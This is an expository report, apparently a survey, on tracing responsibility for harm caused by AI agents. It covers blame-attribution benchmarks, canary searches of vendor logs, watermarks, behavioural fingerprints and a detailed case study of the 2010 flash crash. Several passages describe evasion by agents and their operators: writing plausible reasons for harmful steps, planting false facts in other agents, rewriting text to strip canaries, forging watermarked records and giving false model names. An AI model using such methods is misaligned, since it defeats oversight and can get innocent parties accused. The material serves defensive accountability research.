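Researchers can avoid the need for human labels by deciding in advance which agents will be at fault. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, December 2025) did this in 87,480 simulated runs, each with 10, 50 or 100 agents. The agents, small programs that learn by trial and error, played two simple games. In one, they requested shares of a limited resource and broke a rule if they took more than a set amount. In the other, they paid into a common fund and broke a rule if they paid less than a set minimum.

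In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned adversarial after 200 of the 2,000 steps. A system that monitored the agents for changes in behaviour raised an alarm after a median of 71 steps. It then ranked the agents by an approximate Shapley share of responsibility. When 10% of the agents were adversarial, the accuracy of its top-ranked suspect averaged 0.97.

That figure is not comparable to the 50% or 33% from the benchmarks, because the task was much easier. The agents' actions were numbers and a fixed rule defined a violation, so nobody had to interpret what an agent meant. The system also did not have to find a decisive step. A run with 100 agents had ten adversaries, so if naming any of them counted as correct, a random guess would be right a tenth of the time. The figure also excludes cases in which the system produced no responsibility score, so a failure to name anybody does not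 lower it.

The size of the suite is also slightly misleading. Its 87,480 runs compared nine systems under many conditions, and only 3,240 tested the complete monitoring system with 10% adversaries. The simulation does show that ranking suspects can work in large groups when the rules are clear and the record is reliable. However, it used an ordinary event log instead of the tamper-evident record that the full design calls for.

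### When a participant misbehaves on purpose

In most of these experiments, one research team runs every agent and has a complete, unaltered log. The agents fail by accident, and the label for each failure identifies a single culprit. An agent that wanted to avoid blame could exploit the way the judges work, for example by writing a plausible reason for each harmful step, or by giving another agent a false fact so that the other agent makes the visible mistake.

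In October, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) relaxed some of these assumptions in *Agent-Canary-Mas*. They built 975 pairs of tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, where agents find one another and exchange work through standard protocols. The tasks in each pair are the same except that a participant misbehaves in one of them. The misbehaving participant has valid credentials and sends only ordinary messages, but it might claim an approval it has no power to give, and a payment agent might then act on the claim.

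The test scored how well an investigator could identify this participant, and the score fell for both missed culprits and wrongly accused agents. The investigator scored 29.7% using only the protocols' own logs. The score rose to 95.5% with evidence that connected the agents, showing who chose the participant, who received its message, who relied on it and what changed as a result. Chen and colleagues' experiment had a similar result, but the effect was much smaller.

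The test still leaves out some of the hardest cases, including agents that collude, stolen or forged credentials, and tampering with the system that records the evidence. Each harmful run has one culprit, and the researchers could see every participant's side of it, which no single company could do in a real dispute.

Mistaken accusations also do more harm in such a dispute than in debugging, because a company that a judge wrongly names may face a lawsuit, while a developer who follows a wrong lead only loses some time. Wang and colleagues say that DCFA is an aid to diagnosis, not an automated mechanism for accountability. On the longer Who&When logs, even the best methods name the wrong step about two-thirds of the time, so their answers are better used to choose which steps a person should examine first.

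## Experiments in tracing an agent to the account behind it

An operator who wants to stay anonymous won't give an agent an identifier. But if the agent relies on a vendor's model, the vendor's logs still link its calls to an account. Chocron and colleagues tested how well canaries can connect a victim's evidence to that account.

### A canary search, step by step

Suppose an agent keeps sending a shop false refund claims. The shop reports it to an authorised party, such as the police or the abuse team of the platform that hosts the shop, which already has an audited arrangement with vendors. The search then takes four steps:

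1. The authorised party plants a canary in something the agent will read. Here it puts a made-up return number, RMA-7T4Q19, in the shop's next reply.
2. It notes when the agent read the reply, say 14:05, and asks each participating vendor to search its logs for a short period around that time.
3. Each vendor looks for the number in the model inputs of every session active in that period.
4. A vendor that finds matches ranks them and looks up the accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the list on for investigation.

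The authorised party never reads the sessions that don't match. The vendor's workload depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of its whole archive.

Planting a canary is easy if the agent answers messages. If it only contacts others, the authorised party has to guess where it will go next, leave canaries there, and set a trigger that records when the agent reads one. If the guess is wrong, the agent doesn't read the canary and the attempt fails, but nobody is accused as a result.

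In the tests, exact-string canaries like the return number worked almost perfectly against operators who were not trying to hide. The vendor's search found every code planted in a conversation or a security exercise. Ordinary processing can still destroy a code before it reaches the model, for example if speech recognition mishears it or a summary omits it. Exact strings are also unreliable against operators trying to avoid detection.

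### Signals carried by meaning

For those operators, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which lie in the meaning or style of a text rather than its exact words. For example, a customer might sound impatient or keep returning to one topic. The agent needs these cues to reply sensibly, and they often survive paraphrase. The vendor looks for them with a classifier, a program trained to judge whether a text has a given property.

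A single property, such as an impatient customer, appears in many innocent conversations, so it isn't enough to identify anyone. The authorised party draws k properties at random from a longer list and keeps the selection secret. A session counts as a match if the classifier finds at least m of the k properties. The list for conversations has 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

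The choice of m is a compromise. If each property turns up with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least m of them is

P = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j),

where the sum runs from j = m to j = k and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j properties out of k. Suppose the classifier finds each property in 10% of ordinary conversations and in 90% of those where somebody planted it. A vendor that insists on all five wrongly flags only 1 ordinary conversation in 100,000, but it finds the right one just 59% of the time. A vendor that asks for three of the five finds the right one 99% of the time and wrongly flags 0.9% of the others. Real properties often occur together, so the actual rates have to come from tests.

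### Results in three settings

For the conversation tests, a small language model wrote 200,000 exchanges of twelve messages each, and the researchers had some of the user's messages rewritten to carry the chosen properties. For the web tests, they planted properties in pages from a collection of 10,000 real documents. In the security exercises, an agent tried to break into 15 practice websites, some with planted properties. The table gives the results with five planted properties. The last column gives the results when an adversary who knew the whole list, but not which five properties were in use, rewrote the text before it reached the model.

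| Setting | Unmarked cases used to measure false positives | Signals required | Marked cases recovered | False positive rate | Recovered despite informed rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | about 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Security exercises | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

The recovery rates are nearly equal without an adversary, but the false positive rate for web pages is seven times the rate for conversations. Requiring all five signals on web pages cut their false positive rate to 2.0% but lowered recovery to 86.3%.

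The security figures are the least certain. The recovery rate appears to be 27 of 28 sessions, and a single false match among the 150 unmarked sessions changes the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity for this setting after seeing how several values performed. In both the web and security tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to analyze and may have raised the recovery rate. The conversations are a much larger sample, but they all came from one small model, and real customers probably vary more.

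An adversary who did not know the list had much less success. Recovery stayed above 92% for web pages and security exercises and fell to 83.1% for conversations. Planting more properties also helped. With nine in each conversation, the vendor recovered 92% of the conversations after informed rewriting if it required two signals, and 47% if it required four. But requiring only two signals produced a false positive rate of 14.2% with five planted properties.

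Evasion also damaged the adversary's own work. In a test with nine planted properties, the altered conversations lost 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers. In the security exercises, with six planted properties, the agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17%. Neither test used the five-property setting in which recovery fell to 19.2%, so the damage in that setting is unknown.

### How many innocent sessions match

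Now suppose 100,000 conversations were open at the vendor when the refund agent read the canary, and only one of them was the agent's. If the vendor requires three of five signals, it can expect about

0.015 × 100,000 = 1,500

false candidates. The right session will be on the list 96.4% of the time, but a candidate picked at random has less than a 1 in 1,500 chance of being the right one. Innocent sessions so outnumber the guilty one that even a low error rate produces far more false matches than true ones. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem.

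A stricter test that required six of nine planted signals had a false positive rate of 0.2%, which still leaves 200 false candidates. It also detected only 79% of the marked conversations, so about one search in five would return nothing but innocent sessions.

The ranking should help reviewers decide where to start, but these rates measure only whether a session made the list. Narrowing the time window reduces the number of false candidates in proportion to the number of conversations searched. If the authorised party knows the time precisely enough to narrow the search to 1,000 conversations, the two tests leave about 15 and 2 false candidates respectively.

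Repeating the search could help more. Suppose the authorised party plants a fresh set of five properties an hour later, while the same 100,000 accounts are still active. If false matches are independent, about 0.015 × 0.015 × 100,000 ≈ 23 innocent accounts will match both times, and the right one will do so 93% of the time. That would mean fewer false matches than the stricter single search and a better chance of finding the right account. But false matches may not be independent, since a company whose agent deals with impatient customers all day might well match twice.

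The vendor also logs what the model wrote, so a reviewer can compare each candidate's output with the refund claims the shop received. This would probably rule out most false candidates, unless the operator changes the output before sending it. Searching for a random code should produce few false candidates to begin with, because an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain the code.

### Watermarks

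A watermark is a hidden pattern that a vendor builds into what the model writes, for example by slightly favouring certain words, whereas a canary enters the model through what the agent reads. Ordinary watermarks identify the model but not the account, because many customers share the same model. If the refund claims carry a watermark, the shop knows which vendor to contact, but the vendor still doesn't know which customer to look for.

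Some newer watermarks carry an account number. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, designed one that can trace text to an individual user. It is meant for cases like a romance scammer who moves to a new platform whenever the old one bans the bot. Tracing the user takes a longer excerpt than detecting the watermark. If several users combine their text, the scheme should identify at least one of them and nobody innocent. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested hidden messages of up to 64 bits, more than enough for a user ID. They criticise most earlier tests for assuming that the text is watermarked, which ignores false positives. In *QuantileMark* (2026), only the vendor can read the ID and link it to a user, so an overseer would need the vendor's help.

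An agent that clicks, books or deletes things may leave too little text for any of these methods to work. *AgentMark* (2026) instead hides an identifier in the agent's choice of actions. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method and calculates that recovering a 128-bit identifier would take at least 422 steps, which is more than many incidents involve. Because the agent's owner has to add the mark, both methods are better suited to an owner who wants to prove that somebody copied an agent than to an overseer looking for an operator in hiding.

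Ji and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could forge a record of actions carrying somebody else's mark. Forgeries always succeeded against a version without their defence. The defence reduced the success rate of one kind of forgery to about 1%, but another kind still succeeded in 76% to 98% of attempts, depending on the model. An overseer who trusted the mark on a forged record would accuse an innocent owner. *PURA* (2026), which presents a text watermark, cautions against punishing anyone on the basis of a detected watermark alone.

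### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

A fingerprint is a pattern in how a model or agent naturally behaves, so nobody has to build it in. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used network traffic and behaviour on a test website to tell six web agents apart from one another, from people and from older crawlers. Their classifier made no mistakes, but it only had to choose from a known list. In a similar test that used only traffic, the classifier in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications.

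These results may not carry over to unfamiliar agents. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recognised 14 models from their clicks and timing in a web browser, with scores of up to 96% on the same kind of measure. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Training on examples from both harnesses brought scores back up to 74–81%. The classifier was also much worse at detecting when a model was not one it had been trained to recognise.

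In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offered attacking agents something valuable, such as login details, and recorded how the agents tried to get it. On two of the services, they identified which of 15 models the agent used in 90% to 92% of runs. In a separate test, they identified which of four harnesses it used 92% of the time. Much of the success with models came from agents that gave their model's name when a service asked for it. When six models had instructions to give false names, the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%, although writing style alone still identified the right model in 77% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues describe their goal as finding out what carried out an attack rather than who was behind it.

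*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that evidence of a model's family does not prove which version it is or which service ran it. It also cites work in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

A fingerprint could still make a canary search more efficient. If only one vendor offers the model, the authorised party can start with that vendor, which spares other vendors' customers from false matches. The fingerprint helps less with an open model that a dozen companies host.

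### Getting a vendor to search

Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest and willing to help. The first known US federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, discussed in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), shows what such help can look like. A suspect had told an undercover investigator about his prompts and the answers he received. Investigators used the warrant to ask OpenAI for the account that had entered one of those prompts and received two long, specific answers. The search resembled one for an exact-string canary, although nobody had planted the text, and Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was highly unlikely.

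She contrasts it with warrants for everyone who searched the web for a certain address, which could cover a suspected arsonist along with party guests and a pizza delivery driver. A search for semantic canaries is more like those warrants, because most of the people it identifies will be innocent.

OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests for user data requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". In a canary request, the requester does not know the account. A unique code might be enough to identify it, but five common properties probably would not be. The shop would face a similar obstacle if it sued, because OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* says that names or internet addresses alone may not be enough to find an account.

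Two other parts of OpenAI's policy on government data requests are a poor fit for canary tracing. OpenAI notifies users before disclosing their data, except where the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances, but the tracing protocol relies on the vendor to keep the request secret from the operator. OpenAI also doesn't promise to keep records unless it receives a valid preservation request, which lasts 90 days and can be extended by another 90. The policy only covers disclosure to governments, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from searching its own logs and suspending an account.

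The legal limits on such searches are also unsettled in the United States. According to *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled in June that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a company. The case involved a geofence warrant, a warrant for data on everyone who was near a certain place at a certain time. The Court left a lower court to decide whether that warrant was reasonable. The ruling concerned location data, not chatbot logs, but similar objections could arise to a canary search because it also covers everyone who was active in a time window.

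### From the account to the principal

Canary tracing doesn't work on agents that run on self-hosted models. An agent that has already stopped won't read a new canary, but any long, unusual passage it is known to have read can serve instead if the vendor still has the logs. A victim who keeps exact copies of the messages they sent, with the times, therefore helps investigators.

Even an exact match shows only that a session received the canary. If the canary was on a public web page, someone else's harmless agent may have read it too. If the shop's owner pasted the exchange into a chatbot to ask for advice, the owner's account would match. If the refund agent passed the return number to a second agent at another company, both accounts could appear in the results. The times of the matches might show which agent received the number first, but not which one decided to make the false claims.

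Chocron and colleagues want vendors to review each match before acting on it, and to set a stricter threshold where a mistake would do more harm. A list of 1,500 candidates might be an acceptable start to a vendor's internal review, but it would be a poor reason to suspend all those accounts or give the names to the police.

As with identifiers, a trace can lead to the right account but the wrong person if someone has stolen the login or hijacked the agent. The account may also belong to a company that resells access to the model and sends requests from thousands of customers through that account. The authorised party would then have to ask that company to search its own logs for the same canary.

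## The disputed cause of the flash crash of May 2010

Finding the right account, and even the right principal, does not show that their agent caused the harm. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, for example, US share prices plunged and then recovered within about half an hour. Many of the orders came from automated programs belonging to competing firms. Regulators identified the biggest seller within twelve days, but researchers and prosecutors were still arguing about the cause years later.

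### Futures, order books and liquidity

The crash started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500, which is an index of large US companies' shares. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. In May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000.

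An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet, arranged by price. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 100 contracts at 1,100 and another 300 at 1,099. Somebody who sells 250 at once uses up the whole first group and half of the second, so the best price a seller can now get is 1,099. A market with more orders near the current price is more liquid, meaning that people can trade more without moving the price.

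High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They supply liquidity when they leave orders in the order book and use it up when they trade against other people's orders. Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

Prices had been falling all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. Unfilled buy orders in the E-mini's order book fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to less than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to Berman (2010), an adviser at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*.

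At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. By 2:40 the waiting buy orders were down to 15,000 contracts. A minute or two later the price began to fall steeply. In about four minutes the E-mini lost around 5% of its value, and the buy orders fell to about 1,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Shortly after trading resumed, the price began to rise.

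Many individual shares were still falling. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

### The official account

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the SEC, which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main findings of the regulators' report. According to the report, the fund company sold contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect shares it already owned. It used a program designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

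That rule made the program sell faster when other people traded more. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If 60,000 had, it would try to sell 5,400, even if the price was collapsing.

At first, high-frequency firms and other buyers absorbed the sales. Some were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. But the high-frequency firms did not want to keep what they had bought, so they started selling too, often to one another. According to the report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster, but the trading added almost no buyers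 who intended to keep the contracts. Meanwhile, many firms that usually supplied liquidity in shares reduced their trading or stopped.

### What the investigators had

The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so the CFTC had its data within a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine the exchanges' order books in one database. The people who supplied the data warned that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond, so the SEC mostly worked minute by minute. This still showed that liquidity dried up first in the E-mini and then in shares. The delay helped Berman argue for a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across markets that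 the SEC had proposed in late May.

The SEC also had teams of 20 or more people interview trading firms, the exchanges and others. They expected to hear about conflicting rules at different exchanges. Instead, firms said they had pulled back from trading because prices were moving too fast, they had reached their limits on risk or losses, and they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Their accounts explain the trouble in shares fairly well, but not why the E-mini fell first.

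### Was the fund's sale the trigger?

CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected a day after the report came out. Its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly. Total volume is also a poor measure, because it counts a contract again each time one fast trader passes it to another.

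Using account records, Kirilenko and colleagues classify an account as a fundamental seller if it sold much more than it bought over the day, and as a fundamental buyer if it bought much more than it sold. Most of these accounts probably belonged to large investors. From 2:32 until the pause, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same period. Without the fund's sales, the gap would have disappeared if everyone else had traded exactly as they did.

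Nanex, a company that sells market data, raised a different objection. It argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would seem to make the fund a less likely culprit. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had obtained the fund's own trading data. The data showed that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. This seems to refute Nanex's claim about how the program sold.

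The timing is harder to explain. The fund's sales did not closely match the price movements, and more than half of them came after 2:45, when the price was recovering. The program sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as the first 35,000. Berman replied that critics had looked for a direct effect on prices, whereas the order had mainly changed how other participants behaved, and that this change took several minutes to spread through the market. His explanation is plausible, but it implies that the sale caused harm only in combination with the other traders' actions.

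### The high-frequency firms

To study those other traders, Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identify the buyer's and seller's accounts in every E-mini trade. More than 15,000 accounts traded from 3 to 6 May. The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout each of the first three days without building up large holdings, and labelled the 16 most active of them High Frequency Traders.

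These 16 accounts made up 34% of trading volume before the crash and 29% on the day. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the fund's sale. They bought as the price began to fall, then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price fell further. The researchers also measured, second by second, how changes in these holdings moved with the price. This relationship did not change significantly during the fall, although it did for slower firms that also bought and sold all day.

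An unchanged pattern can still do damage in new circumstances. The two Amazon booksellers also followed the same rules every day while the price of their book rose to $23 million. An earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), concluded that high-frequency trading seemed to have made the fall worse. The published version makes no causal claims about high-frequency traders' holdings, because holdings and prices affect each other. Neither version is fully independent of the official account, because that account drew on the researchers' preliminary analysis and several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC.

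Berman's findings for shares were similarly mixed. Seventeen high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the value traded, about their usual proportion, and seemed to take as much liquidity as they provided. He rejected both the claim that they directly caused the crash and the claim that they steadied the market.

### Broken links between markets

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer evidence, which they call "suggestive", that a breakdown in arbitrage between markets was another factor. A large seller of E-minis normally benefits from buyers in other markets, because arbitrageurs connect those markets to the E-mini market. If that connection fails, the seller has only the buyers on one exchange, and the price drops further.

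Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers would pay for a fund that tracks the same index. Yueshen and a co-author estimate that the seller blamed for the crash was also harmed by it, losing between $98.6 million and $229.8 million because of poor prices. Madhavan (2012) also found, in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, that measures of how widely trading was spread across exchanges helped explain the extreme price movements.

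Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the link between the E-mini and the index fund failed at about 2:44:27, at least two minutes after the E-mini's steep fall began. The failure therefore probably did not start that fall, though it may have made it deeper, and it may matter more for individual shares.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, used more detailed data and found another possible cause. From 2:42:45, some trades in the index fund reached the public price feed late, without a label to show that they were old. For more than three minutes, the published price flickered between current and outdated values. It changed by over 50 cents within a quarter of a second 878 times that day, but never more than once on the other 33 days they checked.

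The faulty feed may have been a cause of the crash, if programs stopped trading because they could not tell the real price, or a symptom, if the rush of trading delayed the reports. Aldrich and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Berman's interviews suggest it was a symptom, because most of the firms that supplied liquidity got their prices directly from the exchanges. But the interviewers had asked about delays in general and did not know about this one.

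### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US government brought criminal and civil charges against Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London whose trading was not part of the official explanation of the crash. He was accused of spoofing in the E-mini on at least twelve days, including the day of the crash. According to the charges, his program typically placed orders to sell 600 contracts at each of four prices slightly away from the current one, and moved the orders as the market moved so that nobody would fill them. On 6 May his orders were worth from $170 million to more than $200 million. For a time they made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book, and almost equalled all the buy orders.

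The accusation also shows a gap in the account-level study. Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every trade, but not on the orders that never led to a trade. Spoofers place orders they hope will not be filled, so most of the evidence for the accusation was outside the study's data.

Aldrich and colleagues had data on the orders but not on who placed them. They confirmed that sell orders well away from the current price were unusually plentiful before the crash, but also on several days in late April and early May when no crash followed. To estimate the effect of such orders, they compared the imbalance between sell and buy orders with the price change over the next five seconds, using 34 days from April 2010 to August 2011. They estimated that adding 2,400 sell contracts where Sarao usually placed his would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).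 Even if this effect built up over every five-second interval for an hour, the total would be about 10 basis points, while the E-mini fell by about 500.

This makes it unlikely that Sarao's orders pushed the price down directly, but the figure is an average taken almost entirely from days without a crash. Orders that barely matter in a healthy market might matter more when few buyers are left. The estimated effect was also stronger when the crash day was included. Aldrich and colleagues suggest this is because Sarao was active on a day when something else drove prices down, but a real effect in a fragile market could also have strengthened the estimate. They acknowledge they cannot rule out that other firms' programs detected the imbalance and withdrew.

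They also argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anybody else could have predicted it. This mattered because US sentencing guidelines for fraud count only reasonably foreseeable losses.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one count of spoofing, and agreed to pay more than $38 million to settle the civil case. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home detention.

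The plea established that he had deceived other traders with orders he meant to cancel. Neither offence required proof that those orders caused the crash, so the plea left open whether it would have happened without him. The spoofing count could not apply to his orders on 6 May, because Congress did not pass the spoofing ban until July 2010. He never stood trial, so no judge or jury had to choose between the government's experts and their critics.

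### Removing one participant at a time

The simplest but-for estimate of the fund's effect subtracts its sales from the account records, which closes the gap between the large sellers and buyers. But that calculation assumes everyone else would have made the same trades without the fund's sales, and they would not have. Some of the buyers bought only because the price was falling, and another large investor might have sold if the fund had not.

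In a simulation, the other traders can react. Aldrich and colleagues built one with two high-frequency programs and a third trader that represents everyone else by buying and selling at random. Once the price has dropped by two steps, the fast programs sell to every buyer at the best price and offer to buy again one step lower. They ran the simulation 100 times at each setting, with and without extra selling like the fund's, and counted a crash whenever the price moved by more than 5% within about a minute.

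| Share of turns taken by ordinary traders | Crashes without the extra selling | Crashes with the extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 70% | 11 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| 50% | 53 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

The count includes sudden rises as well as falls. Without the extra selling, the two should be about equally common, so the fund's effect on falls alone is probably larger than the effect shown in the table. In this model, the answer depends heavily on how many ordinary traders are present. The market nearly always stays stable despite the sale if there are plenty of them, but is likely to become unstable even without the sale if there are very few. Nobody knows which row best matches the afternoon of 6 May.

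Some evidence suggests that bad market conditions alone were not enough to cause the crash. The same researchers compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, when the market was under similar stress and the exchange handled a record number of messages, but trading stayed orderly. With only one comparison day, they cannot determine which of the many differences between the two days mattered.

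The only estimate of Sarao's effect on the crash is based on the average effect of similar orders. It suggests that he was unlikely to be a but-for cause, but it is not a simulation of the crash without his orders.

The effect of removing the high-frequency firms is the hardest to estimate, because it requires an assumption about what would have taken their place. Without them, the market would have lost some of the selling and the hot-potato trading, but also many of the first buyers. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites simulations in which either fewer high-frequency traders or a smaller sell order greatly reduced the fall, which suggests that both contributed. In the model from *Rock around the Clock* (2014), high-frequency traders choose at random between buying and selling, and a crash can follow when most of them happen to sell. But these results depend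 on the rules that the researchers gave the programs, and Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not accurately describe real firms.

*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that 95% of the trading at the peak of the crash was a response to other trading. If that is right, the harm came largely from the interaction among traders, but the figure does not show which trades the rest depended on.

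The regulators could link every E-mini trade to an account, and they had the order book and interviews with many of the firms, so the disagreement was not about who had traded. They could not find out how thousands of accounts would have behaved if one had stayed away. Aldrich and colleagues note that researchers could not see the instructions inside the trading programs or reproduce the decisions of the human traders. A formal definition of cause would not have provided that information, and none of these studies would meet the replay standard that Sardianos and colleagues set for causal claims about AI agents.

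### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The crash resembles cases in which AI agents with different principals cause harm together. Each program followed its own instructions, and nobody seems to have planned the result. The fund's program responded to trading volume that its own sales had helped to create. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the firms that bought from the fund generally used similar algorithms, so they tended to react in the same way at the same time. Agents built on the same language model might also react alike, even if their operators have no contact with one another.

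Safety measures can also interact badly. Many firms had their own rules for pausing in extreme conditions, but they paused at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and the other half sits, so that many people can't see. Similarly, a rule that lets an agent stop when it is unsure may protect its principal but leave the remaining agents worse off.

However, the trading programs were much simpler than today's agents. They could only place, change and cancel orders, and everything they did was recorded as prices, quantities and times. Investigators did not have to interpret messages or work out whether one program had persuaded another. The E-mini also traded on a single exchange, which recorded the account behind each order, and regulators could demand those records. In the terms that Reid and colleagues use, this was federated governance with an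 unusually strong authority. AI agents that meet by email or on the open web have nothing similar, so an investigator might never have enough evidence to reach the kind of disagreement that followed the flash crash.

Harm involving AI agents could be easier to trace in one respect, because investigators can replay the agents if their operators have saved the data required for a replay. This may be practical within one company. After an incident like the flash crash, investigators would need cooperation from thousands of principals, including any who expected the replay to show that their agent was at fault.

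## What later market crashes and audit trails add

After the flash crash of 2010, regulators knew which accounts had traded but could not determine which had caused the fall. Investigators of three later crashes had very different records, so comparing those cases gives some idea of how much it helps to have better records.

The table draws mainly on three official accounts: a joint staff report by the U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies, the BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) serves central banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in Britain.

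| | US government debt, 15 October 2014 | Sterling, 7 October 2016 | European shares, 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and speed | ten-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points in six minutes, then mostly recovered | fell 9–10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds | index just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes |
| Data | orders and trades on the main electronic platforms | a small part of the currency market, plus futures | one bank's internal records |
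| Could investigators identify participants? | yes | not from the main trading data | yes, down to the trader |
| Conclusion | no single cause | several factors, no single driver | one mistyped order, whose sales "coincided" with the fall |

### Names without a culprit

A Treasury security is a loan to the US government. Its yield, the annual return a buyer gets, falls when its price rises. Just after 9:33 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year Treasuries was 2.02%. It fell to 1.86% in about six minutes and was back at 1.99% five minutes later. The only notable news that day, a slightly weak retail sales report, had come out an hour earlier.

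The investigators could rebuild the order books to the millisecond or finer. They had identifiers for the firms behind the orders, matched firms across the markets for Treasury securities and Treasury futures, and compared the day with 16 others. They lacked data on dealers' trades with customers and on related contracts such as interest-rate swaps.

These records let them test particular suspicions. They found no huge trade of the kind a typing error would produce. Two orders to buy 3,000 and 2,100 futures contracts arrived near the start, but orders of that size were common on the comparison days and seldom moved prices much. The two orders could still have had an unusually large effect this time, because the order book for ten-year securities held only about a fifth of its usual volume of orders.

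The firms' names also made it possible to identify trades in which the same firm was both buyer and seller. As the price rose, these made up about 15% of trading in ten-year securities, compared with under 6% on the other days. The U.S. Treasury report suggests that these firms were running several programs at once, which happened to trade with one another. Without the names, an investigator might have assumed that the programs belonged to different firms.

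Firms could also affect others without trading. A few that hardly traded that day cancelled so many orders that the futures exchange took longer to process everyone else's. The cancelled orders were too far from the current price to move it directly, but some programs watch for such delays and adjust to them. The investigators could not tell whether the cancellations or the self-trading had helped cause the price swing. They did establish that both main groups of traders had cut their risks. Fast trading firms offered smaller quantities, while bank dealers offered worse prices and at times stopped offering to sell.

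### A trigger nobody could see

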